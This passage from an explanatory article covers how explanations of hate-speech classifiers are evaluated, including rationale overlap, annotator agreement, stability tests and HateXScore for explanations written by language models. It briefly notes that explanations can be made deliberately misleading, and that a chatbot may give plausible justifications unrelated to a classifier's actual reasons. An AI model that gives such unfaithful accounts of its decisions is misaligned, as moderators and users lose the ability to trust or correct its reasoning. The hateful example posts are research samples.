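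Papers also define overlap F1 differently, so the same highlight can score 0, 0.50 or 0.57. Mathew and colleagues describe the overlap between two *spans*, or runs of text. If we take that literally, the highlighted run "vermin, send them" matches the human run "vermin, send" because they overlap by two thirds. "People" and "home" remain unmatched, so the post scores 0.50. The appendix of Muscato and colleagues gives a formula without a threshold, which gives 0.57 here and always equals token F1. Their published columns for the two scores differ, so they probably calculated something else.

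### When annotators disagree

All these scores treat the human rationale as the right answer. Whether it deserves that depends on how far the annotators agreed with each other, which researchers usually measure with Krippendorff's α:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

α is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random marking. Muscato and colleagues report α = 0.49 for the rationales in HateXplain and 0.62 for those in HateBRXplain. The HateXplain annotators therefore disagreed about half as much as they would have by marking words at random. Two people who each mark five or six words at random in a 23-word post will differ on about 36% of the words. Half of that is roughly 18%, or about four words per post, which is a lot when the rationales have only five or six.

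Muscato and colleagues also calculated the average overlap between annotators as 0.35 and 0.67. They label both figures with the name of the Portuguese dataset, but the lower one presumably belongs to HateXplain. If so, two people who marked the same HateXplain post would typically fall short of the overlap required of a classifier's highlight, which must be above 0.5. A plausibility score is hard to interpret without this measure of human agreement.

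Researchers have to merge differing rationales before they can calculate most of these scores. Suppose the first annotator of the vermin post marked "vermin, send, home", the second "vermin, send, them, home" and the third "people, vermin". A *majority* rationale keeps the words that at least half of them marked, and a *union* keeps every word that anyone marked. The table shows how the highlight "people, vermin, send, them" scores against each.

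| Human answer | Words | Overlap | Match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | vermin, send, home | 0.40 | no | 0.57 |
| Union | people, vermin, send, them, home | 0.80 | yes | 0.89 |
| Second annotator alone | vermin, send, them, home | 0.60 | yes | 0.75 |
| Third annotator alone | people, vermin | 0.50 | no | 0.67 |

Changing only the rule for merging annotators' rationales turns a failure into a clear success. The rule can also change from post to post. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) keep a word if at least 50% of the available annotators marked it. When a post has only two rationales, one vote is enough, so the majority rationale is the union of the two.

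A *soft* rationale scores each word by the share of annotators who marked it, without taking a vote. "Vermin" gets 1, "send" and "home" get 0.67, and "people" and "them" get 0.33. Mathew and colleagues trained their classifiers on soft rationales, rescaled so that the values for each post add up to 1.

A majority vote can remove words that only one annotator marked, as an example from Muscato and colleagues shows. A post attacks supporters of immigration and Islamic culture as "idiot liberal progressives". Two annotators called it hateful and marked words such as "immigration" and "islamic". The third called it offensive rather than hateful, and was the only one to mark "idiot", "refugees" and "culture". The majority rationale drops all three words, so a classifier would lose points for highlighting "idiot", the plainest insult in the post.

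The third annotator had different reasons because they had reached a different verdict, and the majority rationale leaves this out. Muscato and colleagues see a wider danger, that a single majority view silences the people best placed to notice subtle harm. If only one annotator in three recognises a coded insult, a majority vote removes the word that a moderator needed to see. They also concede that some disagreement comes from mistakes or unreliable annotators. With three marks per post, some made by people defending another person's label, nobody can tell an expert minority from a careless one. Soft rationales seem the better default because they keep the minority's marks, even if they keep some of the mistakes too.

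### Training a classifier to match human reasons

Human rationales can also serve as training material. BERT has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and every head produces its own set of attention weights. Eilertsen and colleagues chose one of these 144 heads and trained it to put its weight on the words that annotators had marked. Training reduces a number called the loss, and theirs has two parts:

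total loss = classification loss + λ × alignment loss

The classification loss is high when the classifier gets labels wrong. For the alignment loss, each marked word has a target of 1 and each unmarked word a target of 0, and the loss is the average squared gap between these targets and the attention weights. If the head spreads its attention evenly over the seven words of the vermin post, the alignment loss is 0.33. If it gives a third of its attention to each of "vermin", "send" and "home", the loss falls to 0.19. It can't fall further, because attention weights add up to 1 and three words cannot all reach their target. This part of the loss applies only to hateful and offensive posts with rationales. The weight λ sets how much the match counts, and in the main experiments it was 10. (Eilertsen and colleagues call it α, but it has nothing to do with agreement between annotators.)

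Adding the alignment loss raised overlap F1 on HateXplain from 0.019 to 0.539. The human rationale included 94% of the words that the trained head highlighted, but the head highlighted only 58% of the words in the rationale.

This caused almost no loss of accuracy. The trained classifier reached 0.696 on HateXplain, against 0.690 for the plain BERT of 2020 and 0.704 for the best competing method. On the Portuguese comments, its classification score stayed within about two points for every λ up to 100. The main drawback is that rationales are more expensive to collect than labels.

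Earlier work had found a clearer trade-off. In *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024) gave the classifier the human rationale and random words from the same post as separate texts, and rewarded it for scoring the rationale higher. They did not change the attention weights. By varying the weight of the reward, they produced a range of classifiers and picked a good compromise for each type of classifier. The table shows the changes on HateXplain, with posts labelled offensive excluded and LIME as the explanation method.

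| Classifier | Accuracy (points) | AUPRC (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | −0.80 | +1.11 |
| BERT-Mini | −0.84 | +2.46 |
| Word counts with logistic regression | −9.35 | +6.96 |

The first two are small versions of BERT, and they lost little accuracy for a small gain. The simple word-count classifier lost a lot, perhaps because it treats a word the same way in every context. The figures may be slightly too favorable, since Resck and colleagues chose the compromises by eye from results on the test data. They also retrained only the last layer of the language models, which limits how much those models could change.

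The newest results point to a small gain instead. Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, trained RoBERTa on union rationales from HateXplain, with hateful and offensive posts merged into one class. Accuracy went from 0.78 to at most 0.80, depending on which explanation method they aligned with the rationales. They also claim better plausibility but report no plausibility scores for the classifier without this training, so their results can't show an improvement. Across these experiments, training on rationales seems to do little harm to the accuracy of BERT-sized classifiers, but it doesn't make them much more accurate.

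### Whether a closer match makes an explanation truer

Resck and colleagues discuss Jacovi and Goldberg's 2021 objection that making plausibility a goal may lead to justifications that convince the user but have little to do with the decision. The explanations would then score higher for human resemblance without being any truer.

Eilertsen and colleagues train one attention head out of 144 and use that same head as the explanation, so the classifier could make its decisions through the other 143 while the trained head displays the words that people like to see. Their results are consistent with this. As λ rose from 0 to 100, the highlights changed almost completely, but performance on HateXplain hardly changed. Comprehensiveness was 0.417, slightly below the 0.447 for plain BERT's attention in the 2020 results. On the Portuguese comments it was 0.454, while LIME and SHAP reached 0.91 and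 0.85 on an ordinarily trained classifier of the same type. Those are different classifiers, so the gap is not conclusive, but there is no sign that faithfulness rose along with the match to people's reasons.

Resck and colleagues reply that they change only the classifier, never the explanation method, and then use LIME to explain the resulting classifier. If LIME's highlights move towards the words people gave as reasons, this should be because the classifier now relies on those words more. The explanation is then more plausible because the decision rests on better reasons, which is what a developer would want. This reply depends on LIME being faithful, which Resck and colleagues openly assume, and it doesn't cover methods that train the explanation itself.

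Those methods can be checked with an independent explanation method. If training changed the classifier's reasons, the change should appear in explanations from both LIME and attention. Mathew and colleagues compared a small recurrent network with and without training on rationales, and report that every score in the table below improved under both explanation methods, though the gains differ greatly in size.

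| Explanation | Training | Token F1 | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | labels only | 0.369 | 0.643 | 0.278 |
| Attention | labels and rationales | 0.506 | 0.841 | 0.281 |
| LIME | labels only | 0.386 | 0.650 | 0.308 |
| LIME | labels and rationales | 0.407 | 0.685 | 0.343 |

Attention shifted substantially towards the words people gave as reasons, but its comprehensiveness rose by only 0.003. LIME's highlights shifted slightly, with a small rise in comprehensiveness. The training therefore probably changed what the classifier relies on, but by much less than the shift in attention suggests. This evidence comes from one small, old network, and LIME itself makes errors. Still, the objection seems right about trained attention, while the reply seems right about methods that don't train the explanation directly.

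Qureshi and colleagues' newer results also show that a developer would pick a different method for plausibility than for faithfulness. On HateXplain, attention was the most plausible, matching the human rationales with a token F1 of up to 0.60, against 0.44 for Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients was the most faithful, because removing the words it highlighted lowered the classifier's confidence by up to 0.74, against 0.64 for attention.

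An explanation that more closely matches annotators' reasons isn't always a better one. Eilertsen and colleagues give the example "Go back to where you came from — but I don't hate all immigrants". Plain BERT gave the most attention to "you", "go" and "back". After training, "all" and "hate" received the most. The researchers count this as progress because annotators had marked those words, but many moderators would say the hostility is in "go back".

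### Rating faithfulness by eye

Some researchers ask people to rate explanations directly instead of using word lists. Muscato and colleagues showed five people 40 posts from HateXplain, each with the classifier's label and its highlighted words. The raters scored plausibility, faithfulness and complexity from 1 to 5. For faithfulness, they judged whether the highlighted words reflected what had likely influenced the prediction, and whether the prediction would change without those words.

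The raters could not tell whether the highlighted words had affected the classifier's score. Two classifiers could both give the vermin post 0.92 and highlight "people, vermin, send, them". If deleting those words lowers the first classifier's score to 0.35 but the second's only to 0.90, the highlight is far more faithful to the first. The raters see the same screen in both cases, so they have no grounds for different ratings. They can only ask themselves whether the words would have influenced their own decision, which is a judgement of plausibility.

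The two posts that Muscato and colleagues describe in detail fit this account. For one, four of the five raters gave plausibility a 4, and four gave faithfulness a 5. For the other, a sexist joke about girls in the Boy Scouts, the plausibility ratings ran from 1 to 4 and the faithfulness ratings from 2 to 4. Raters of the second post therefore disagreed both about whether the words made sense and about whether the classifier had used them. Two posts are only an illustration, but it is odd for raters to disagree about faithfulness when one rerun of the classifier could settle the question.

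An older experiment shows that people can prefer a less faithful explanation. In *ToxCCIn* (Xiang, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2021), annotators compared three-word explanations from two classifiers without knowing which was which. One was logistic regression, which calculates its score by adding up a fixed weight for each word or word pair, so its explanation comes directly from that calculation. The other was a BERT classifier also trained to find the words people mark as toxic. Where the annotators agreed with each other, they preferred BERT's words in 53.7% of cases and those of logistic regression in 24.0%.

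Logistic regression did worse in the comparison, although its explanations follow directly from its arithmetic. It often highlighted words that are common in toxic comments but harmless in the comment being judged, such as the name of a group. These highlights looked poor because the classifier was relying on poor evidence. Xiang and colleagues were at least clear about what they measured, since they define a model as interpretable if people would consider the words it highlights a reasonable justification.

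Their BERT classifier also wrongly flagged a comment in which somebody claimed never to have seen a suspect identified as a "brown" man. "Brown" had the highest score of any word, 0.527. When the researchers replaced "suspect" with "mom", the score for "brown" fell to 0.141, and with "scammer" it rose to 0.972. A reader of the highlight would conclude that "brown" triggered the flag, but the score for "brown" depended heavily on "suspect", which the highlight didn't emphasise. No rater could have seen this dependence, which the researchers found by editing the sentence and running the classifier again.

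Ratings by eye are still a useful measure of plausibility. A rater can accept "scum" where an annotator marked "vermin", which any word-matching score would count as a mismatch. But the highlight may sway raters, because they see it before forming their own view, whereas annotators mark words without seeing the classifier's highlight.

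## Testing whether an explanation survives small changes

Replacing "suspect" with "mom" changed the meaning of the comment, so the change in the score for "brown" was expected. A stability test instead makes a change that should not matter and checks whether the explanation stays the same. Stability tests have four common versions.

| Test | What changes | What a different explanation may mean |
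|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Only the explanation method's random numbers | The method took too few samples |
| Harmless edit | The wording or spelling of the post | The method is fragile, or the classifier decides the edited post on other grounds |
| Retraining | The random seed for training the classifier | Two classifiers reach the same verdict by different routes |
| Second method | The explanation method | The methods measure different things, or at least one of them is wrong |

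The rerun should come first, because a noisy method will also look unstable in the other tests.

### Measuring how far an explanation moved

Suppose the vermin post contains "verm1n" instead of "vermin". The classifier's probability falls only from 0.92 to 0.90, but the highlighted words change from "people, vermin, send, them" to "those, people, them, home".

**Top-word overlap** is the intersection over union already used for human rationales, and many papers call it the Jaccard index. The two highlights share two of six words:

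overlap = 2 / 6 = 0.33

Two random four-word highlights of this seven-word post would have an average overlap of 0.42, so the new highlight resembles the old one less than chance would predict. But replacing just one word of a four-word highlight lowers the overlap to 0.60, so a middling score is less alarming than it looks.

**Rank correlation** compares the order of all the words. Spearman's version is:

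ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of words and d is the difference between a word's two ranks. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. If the original order is "vermin, people, send, them, home, those, are" and the new one is "people, home, them, those, send, verm1n, are", the squared differences add up to 44 and ρ = 0.21. Spearman's formula treats a swap at the bottom of the list like a swap at the top, although a moderator sees only the top. Rank-biased overlap deals with this by comparing the top word, then the top two, then the top three and so on, with less weight on each longer list. If each step counts half as much as the one before, the two orders score about 0.25.

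The choice of measure can decide whether a method appears stable. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (Burger, Walter and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a patient's message about heartburn changes slightly, with "vomit" becoming "puked". The LIME explanations for the two versions score 0.75 on one version of rank-biased overlap, 0.72 on top-word overlap, 0.50 on a Spearman measure and 0.10 on a measure labelled Kendall's tau. The last figure probably reflects an unusual definition. Kendall's tau normally compares the order of every pair of words, but the paper's formula counts the positions at which the two lists have different words, so moving one word up a list can create mismatches at many positions.

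**The local Lipschitz estimate** also takes the size of the edit into account. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, define it as the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input:

L(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ close to x

The explanation of x is e(x), and the double bars stand for distance. A high value means some small edit changes the explanation a lot. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say no single value is ideal, so the estimate is only useful for comparing methods. They ran their tests on tabular data and images, where distance is easier to define than for text.

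*Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2022) adapted the estimate to text. The distance between two explanations is (1 − r) / 2, where r is the correlation between their word weights. One of the paper's measures of distance between texts is (1 − s) / 2, where s is a language model's similarity score for the two sentences. The values of r and s below are invented.

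| Edit to the vermin post | r | Explanation distance | s | Text distance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "vermin" becomes "verm1n" | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 8 |
| Exclamation mark added | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 10 |

The estimate is 10, which comes from the exclamation mark edit. That edit changed the explanation less but was also much smaller. Trying more edits can raise the estimate but never lower it, so comparing methods fairly requires testing each on the same edits. The result also depends on the model that judges similarity. If that model doesn't recognise "verm1n" and returns s = 0.50, the ratio for that edit falls to 1.6 and the change in the explanation looks unremarkable.

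### Explaining the same post twice

In *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) proposed two indices that measure how much LIME's random deletions change its explanations from run to run.

*Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (Burger, Chen and Le, 2023) provides the most useful figures for text. Burger and colleagues used LIME to explain the decisions of three BERT-type classifiers, with between 1,000 and 7,000 altered copies of each text, and compared the results with those from LIME's default of 5,000. The explanations were on average 82% similar for tweets, 84% for descriptions of medical symptoms and 71.5% for film reviews. None of these was a hate speech task, though the tweets were about as short as many posts that moderators see. The figures combine random noise with the effect of sample size, because the study varied the number of copies instead of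 repeating the same run.

They also observed that earlier work with only 500 copies had exaggerated LIME's instability. More copies reduce the noise, but each one requires another run of the classifier. Five thousand runs may be acceptable for a disputed post but are hardly practical for every post in the queue.

Some versions of SHAP also use random sampling, so their results can also change between runs. TreeSHAP calculates the values exactly for classifiers built from decision trees, and in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), ten runs on the same input gave identical results. Integrated Gradients and attention involve no random sampling, so they pass the rerun test automatically, and a perfect score is no evidence in their favour. In *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026), which used records of business processes, LIME's stability varied with the type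 of classifier much more than SHAP's did.

A tester needs to know this noise level before interpreting any other test. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) calls it the seed-noise floor and measures it for LIME and SHAP on tabular data. If rerunning LIME on the unedited vermin post gives an average overlap of 0.60, then part of the fall to 0.33 comes from LIME's own randomness rather than from "verm1n". *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) separates this noise from the effect of edits by calculating Krippendorff's α across five explanations of one document, and then separately for the original and five edited versions.

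### Choosing edits that should not matter

An edit is a fair test only if it preserves the post's meaning and leaves the classifier's probability roughly the same. Burger, Chen and Le require that the predicted class stay the same, that a similarity score for meaning stay above a threshold, and that the edits replace only a limited share of the words and none of the top-ranked ones. Replacing a top-ranked word would naturally change the explanation.

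For moderation, it isn't enough to require that a test edit leave the predicted class unchanged. In one news item that Ivankay and colleagues edited, the classifier still predicted "Sci/Tech", but its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.95, so perhaps the explanation should have changed too. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola give a clearer example, in which a barely visible edit to a photograph of a dog moved the probability only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, yet the explanation looked remarkably different.

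A tester could reasonably require the probability to stay within 0.05 of the original. The table applies that rule to invented edits of the vermin post.

| Edited post | Probability | Fair test? |
|---|---|---|
| Those people are vermin, send them home! | 0.92 | Yes |
| Those people are vermin, so send them home | 0.91 | Yes |
| Those people are verm1n, send them home | 0.90 | Yes, but report it separately, because it alters the top-ranked word |
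| Those people are pests, send them home | 0.71 | No, the probability moved too far |
| Those rats are vermin, send them home | 0.89 | No, the meaning changed |

The rats sentence passes the probability rule, and it might also pass an automatic similarity check because only one word differs, so a person has to read the edits, or at least a sample of them.

Ivankay and colleagues also measure how much an edit increases grammatical errors and how improbable the new text is under a language model. These checks suit news articles, but they would penalise "verm1n", the kind of spelling people use to get past filters. For moderation, taking respellings from real posts seems better than insisting on fluent synonyms.

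### Disguised spellings, dialect and reclaimed slurs

BERT-type classifiers usually split an unfamiliar spelling into fragments. If "verm1n" becomes four fragments, an explanation method may divide the word's importance among them, so each fragment could rank below "home". The highlight has changed, but the classifier may still depend on the word as a whole. Testers should add up the fragments' importance scores before ranking the words. They should also count "verm1n" and "vermin" as the same word, or a stable highlight would score only 0.60. Burger and colleagues (2025) make a similar allowance for synonyms, which raises top-word overlap in the heartburn example from 0.72 to 0.90.

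To test the effect of dialect, a tester can rewrite a post from dialect into standard English. But if the classifier then gives it a different probability, the pair fails the fairness rule and drops out of the test. The remaining pairs are those where dialect made little difference to the classifier, so the stability score may look good because the worst cases are missing. Reporting how many pairs dropped out for each dialect would reveal this. An overall average can also hide differences between groups of users. *GESD* (2026) proposes comparing stability between groups, so that none receives significantly less stable explanations than another. Its measure is not specific to dialect, but a platform could apply it to posts in different dialects.

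A small edit can reverse the meaning of a post when a slur is reclaimed. "Us vermin are staying home tonight" could be a joke by someone from the group under attack. It shares "vermin" and "home" with the original post, but a moderator needs the explanation to show how "us" changes the meaning. Highlighting the same words in both posts would be a fault, or at least a sign that the classifier can't distinguish self-mockery from abuse.

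### Retraining the classifier

If a platform retrains its classifier to catch new spellings after removing a post but before reviewing the appeal, the explanation may highlight different parts of the post the second time, even though the verdict is the same. Some of the difference may come from the new training data, but some may come only from the random numbers used to start training.

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, isolated the effect of random starting values on explanations. They trained pairs of BERT-type classifiers on the same data with different starting values in the final layers. For texts where both classifiers made the same prediction, they compared the 25% of words ranked most important in each explanation. The average overlap was 68% for simple gradients, 65% for SHAP and 56% for Integrated Gradients.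 The texts were financial headlines, film reviews (single sentences and whole reviews) and biographies, not hate speech.

Replacing one word in a five-word highlight lowers the overlap to 67%, so the first two averages reflect fairly small changes. But the overlap varied widely for Integrated Gradients, from 35% to 82% depending on the dataset and the classifier. Zafar and colleagues suggest redundancy as one cause. In "Those people are vermin, parasites and scum", one classifier might rely mostly on "vermin" and another on "scum", and both highlights could be faithful.

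*On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* (2021) found that random starting values had only a limited effect on word scores, though the effect was larger for longer sentences.

In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) show that how much explanations vary with the random seed used in training depends on what the classifier has to learn. They trained RoBERTa 200 times on each task with different seeds and kept 100 classifiers of equivalent accuracy. For each text, they measured how closely each classifier's explanation correlated with the average of the others. Their explanation method traces the score back through the network without random sampling, so the differences between explanations came from the classifiers.

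When classifiers had to tell ten-word sentences containing "John" from sentences containing "James", the explanations were almost identical. The researchers then replaced "James" with random words, so that only the absence of "John" identified the second class. The correlation between explanations for that class fell to about 0.7, although the classifiers could still learn the task perfectly. This kind of explanation can highlight only words that are present. By analogy, explanations of why a post is *not* hateful are probably less stable than explanations of why it is, and explanations for hateful posts without an obvious slur may also be less stable. Because the sentences were artificial, the 0.7 figure shouldn't be assumed to hold for a real moderation system.

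Longer highlights might make explanations more stable. *More Than Words* (2021) ranked whole sentences in film reviews instead of single words, and the top quarter of sentences was identical for two differently initialised classifiers in 53% of cases. Highlighting sentences could suit long comments, but it is little use when a post has only one sentence.

Switching to a different kind of classifier can change explanations further. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* compared models that made the same prediction from tabular data, and in 76.8% of pairs, at least one of the three most important features differed. A platform planning an update should therefore retrain the old classifier with a new seed as a baseline. If changing only the seed gives an overlap of 0.65 and the update gives 0.63, the new data probably had little effect on the explanations. An overlap of 0.40 would suggest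 that the update changed what the classifier relies on.

### When explanation methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 said they had often seen different methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. In 86% of responses to a separate survey, practitioners either resolved the conflict by an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve it.

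Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, on a small recurrent network that sorted news by topic. They looked at the top 11 words of each text. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of these words appeared in both lists at the same rank. This measure is very strict. If LIME ranks "vermin, people, send, them" and SHAP ranks "people, vermin, them, send", agreement on rank is zero, but a moderator who sees the words highlighted without their ranks would see no difference. Across all the words, not just the top 11, LIME's rank correlation with the other methods was between 0.4 and 0.6, and SHAP's was between 0.2 and 0.4. These correlations are still low for methods that developers often treat as interchangeable.

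Few stability figures are available for moderation classifiers. Muscato and colleagues include no stability measure in their recent evaluation of hate speech explanations. *RECAST* (2021), which presents a tool for explaining toxicity scores, reports an average overlap of 0.79 between gradient and attention highlights. Its formula divides the number of shared words by the number of words in the smaller highlight, so the "verm1n" example would score 0.50 instead of 0.33. For two highlights of equal length, 0.79 corresponds to a top-word overlap of about 0.65.

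Which methods agree seems to vary between experiments. Krishna and colleagues found higher agreement among gradient methods, but *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) found that LIME and one version of SHAP agreed most. Pairs that included Integrated Gradients were among those that agreed least. For most pairs, agreement also rose as more words were compared, so results from a single highlight length can be misleading.

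*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement between two explanation methods is informative only when both are designed to calculate the same quantity. LIME and plain gradients are not, so they can differ without either being wrong. The paper recommends first checking that both methods explain the same output and divide the text into the same units. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) points to another cause of disagreement, which is that methods can be biased towards particular words or positions regardless of the classifier. The researchers tested six methods partly on artificial sequences of full stops and commas, where such biases are easier to isolate.

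Agreement between explanation methods doesn't prove that they are faithful either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes this agreement part of a classifier's training, so developers can increase it on purpose. They can also deliberately make explanations misleading.

### When an explanation ought to change

A method that always highlights the longest word is perfectly stable but reveals nothing about the classifier. Zafar and colleagues' results suggest that real methods share this fault to some degree. With simple gradients, a trained classifier's top words overlapped by 68% with those of another trained classifier and by 69% with those of a classifier whose final layers contained random numbers, so much of the apparent stability had little to do with what those layers learned in training. With SHAP, the overlap fell from 65% to 29%, which is much more reassuring. Any stability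 score for retraining should be reported alongside this comparison.

The classifier may also cause an explanation to be unstable. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves, for one gradient method and a variant of LIME, that the guarantee of stability weakens as the classifier's score responds more sharply to small changes in the input. Replacing the explanation method would not make the classifier less sensitive to those changes.

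Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept that the right amount of stability depends on the purpose. A developer looking for faults needs to see every influence on the decision, including erratic ones, while someone who wants to understand the subject as well as the classifier needs the influences that persist across similar inputs. In moderation, the first purpose seems more important, because a stable explanation of an erratic classifier would hide the problem from the people who must fix it. *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* (2024) treats sensitivity to edits designed to fool the classifier as a strength in an explanation. By this measure, LIME and SHAP are among the best methods, and plain gradients are the worst.

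The overlap of 0.33 for "verm1n" doesn't show whether the new highlight is wrong. To find out, the tester can delete "verm1n" from the edited post and run the classifier again. If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.40, the classifier still depended on the word and the explanation method missed it. If it only falls to 0.88, the classifier no longer needed the word, and "those, people, them, home" may accurately describe a decision that now rests on much weaker evidence.

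## Scoring written explanations from language models

A highlight consists of words from the post, so a tester can delete "verm1n" and run the classifier again. A written explanation might not contain any of the post's words. Suppose a language model flags the vermin post and writes, "This compares an ethnic group to pests and demands its expulsion." That sentence contains none of the annotators' words ("vermin", "send" and "home"), so it has no overlap with the human rationale, although most moderators would accept it.

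Users and moderators will probably see more explanations written by language models. Meta announced in March 2026 that it plans to use advanced AI models for moderation. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) lists better explanations for users as a potential benefit and hallucinations as a risk. The Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, has asked the public to recommend ways to test and audit such systems.

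### Why word-level tests do not carry over

Apart from paraphrase, written explanations are hard to score because they can cite a rule that is in the platform's policy but not in the post, or name a target that the post leaves open. For example, "those people" could be anyone, so "ethnic group" is an inference, probably from "send them home".

Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, add that many texts are toxic in ways that no single word captures. Most existing tests also require a meaningful altered version of the text, which is hard to write in these cases.

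The order of the verdict and the explanation also matters. Each word a language model writes can depend only on the text before it, so an explanation that follows the verdict cannot have influenced it. If the reasoning comes first, it can influence the verdict but doesn't have to, because the post alone may already have determined the verdict.

### Explaining another classifier's decision

In the cases above, one model both labels a post and explains the label. A platform could instead keep its traditional classifier, pass each post and label to a chatbot, and ask for a justification. The chatbot would have no access to the classifier's internal workings. If the classifier flagged the pest-control advertisement because of the word "vermin", the chatbot might justify the label by writing that the advertisement attacks migrants in coded language, even though that was not why the classifier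 flagged it.

*CAuSE*, from December 2025, tries to tie the written explanation to the classifier's internal state without changing the classifier. It explains classifiers that process images and text together, including one that detects offensive memes.

1. The classifier turns the meme into a list of numbers, its hidden state, from which it calculates the verdict.
2. A small network translates the hidden state into a starting point for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.
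3. GPT-2 writes the explanation, in a style it learned from explanations written by people.
4. During training, a copy of the classifier's final layers receives GPT-2's numerical output and must reach the same verdict as the original.
5. Training also includes swaps. The method records the values of some neurons for one meme and inserts them while the network processes another. The original and the copy must react to the swap in the same way.

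The swaps make the test harder because a copy that had only learned to guess the right verdicts would probably react differently to them. *CAuSE* includes a proof that a system trained perfectly in this way mirrors the classifier's causal structure.

However, the proof seems to guarantee less than a moderator would want. The copy takes as input GPT-2's numerical scores for every word in its vocabulary, which contain far more information than the finished sentence, so the scores could contain the classifier's real reason even if the sentence doesn't. The explainer learns its wording from explanations that people found plausible, because nobody has a record of the classifier's true reasons to train it on. It also needs retraining for each combination of classifier and dataset, which would be a nuisance for a platform that updates its classifier often.

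### How HateXScore works

Hu and Lee (2026), in *HateXScore*, offer a more practical check for models that explain their own decisions. It has five steps.

1. Check whether the explanation states a conclusion, such as "text is hateful". The conclusion score is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't.
2. Find the words that the explanation quotes from the post, mask them, and run the model again. The quotation score depends on how far the probability of hate, p, moves.
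3. Look for a protected group in the explanation. The default list comes from the United Nations, and a platform can substitute its own. The group score is 1 or 0. For hateful posts, the software also checks that the explanation connects the group with the hateful content.
4. Check whether the decision fits the quotation and group scores. The consistency score is 1 or 0.
5. Take the plain average of the four scores.

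The formulas for the quotation score are:

hateful decision: |p(post) − p(masked post)|

"not hateful" decision: 1 − |p(post) − p(masked post)|

An explanation that quotes nothing, or quotes the entire post, gets 0. For a hateful decision, the formula is comprehensiveness without the sign.

A "hateful" decision is consistent if the quotation score is at least 0.3 and the explanation names a group. A "not hateful" decision is consistent if the quotation score is below 0.3 and the explanation names no group. Hu and Lee chose 0.3 as a lenient threshold, and the ranking of models changed little at lower thresholds.

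If masking "vermin" lowers the probability for the vermin post from 0.92 to 0.48, the quotation score is 0.44. The table compares three explanations that all conclude the post is hateful.

| Explanation | Conclusion | Quotation | Group | Consistency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes "vermin", names no group | 1 | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Quotes "vermin", names a listed group | 1 | 0.44 | 1 | 1 | 0.86 |
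| Quotes nothing, names a listed group | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

Hu and Lee tested seven language models on six datasets in English, Chinese and Korean. These are four of the results for HateXplain:

| Model | Conclusion | Quotation | Group | Consistency | Total | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.677 | 0.980 | 0.866 | 0.881 | 0.766 |
| Qwen-7B | 1.000 | 0.607 | 0.888 | 0.798 | 0.823 | 0.702 |
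| Gemma-27b | 1.000 | 0.365 | 0.897 | 0.630 | 0.723 | 0.571 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.000 | 0.195 | 0.815 | 0.320 | 0.583 | 0.670 |

Mistral-7B classified posts more accurately than Gemma-27b but explained its decisions much worse by this measure, because masking the words it quoted usually made little difference to its decision. Accuracy alone would not reveal this problem. The conclusion score does not distinguish the models on this dataset, since all seven scored 1.000.

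None of these models is current. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), which applied the rules of the social network Bluesky, used gpt5.6-terra and gemini3.5-flash as its frontier models. The ranking in the table is now of historical interest, but a tester could still apply the method to newer models that give a probability with their verdicts.

### Agreement with three annotators

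Three expert annotators judged 600 of GPT-4o's explanations, half of them for hateful posts. They recorded whether each explanation quoted relevant words that influenced the prediction and whether it named the correct group. Hu and Lee then treated their software as a fourth annotator and calculated Fleiss' κ, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Judgement | Three annotators | With the software added |
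|---|---|---|
| Quotation | 0.758 | 0.783 |
| Group | 0.731 | 0.746 |

Agreement rose slightly in both cases, so the software's scores seem to agree with people's scores at least as well as people's scores agree with each other. This is good evidence for the group score, because a reader can see whether an explanation names the right target.

The evidence for the quotation score is weaker than it looks because the annotators did not see the result of masking the quoted words. Like the raters in Muscato and colleagues' study, they could only judge plausibility. High agreement suggests that GPT-4o usually relied on words that people also consider important, but it doesn't show that people can detect when it relied on something else. Mistral-7B, whose quotations mattered least, was also not included.

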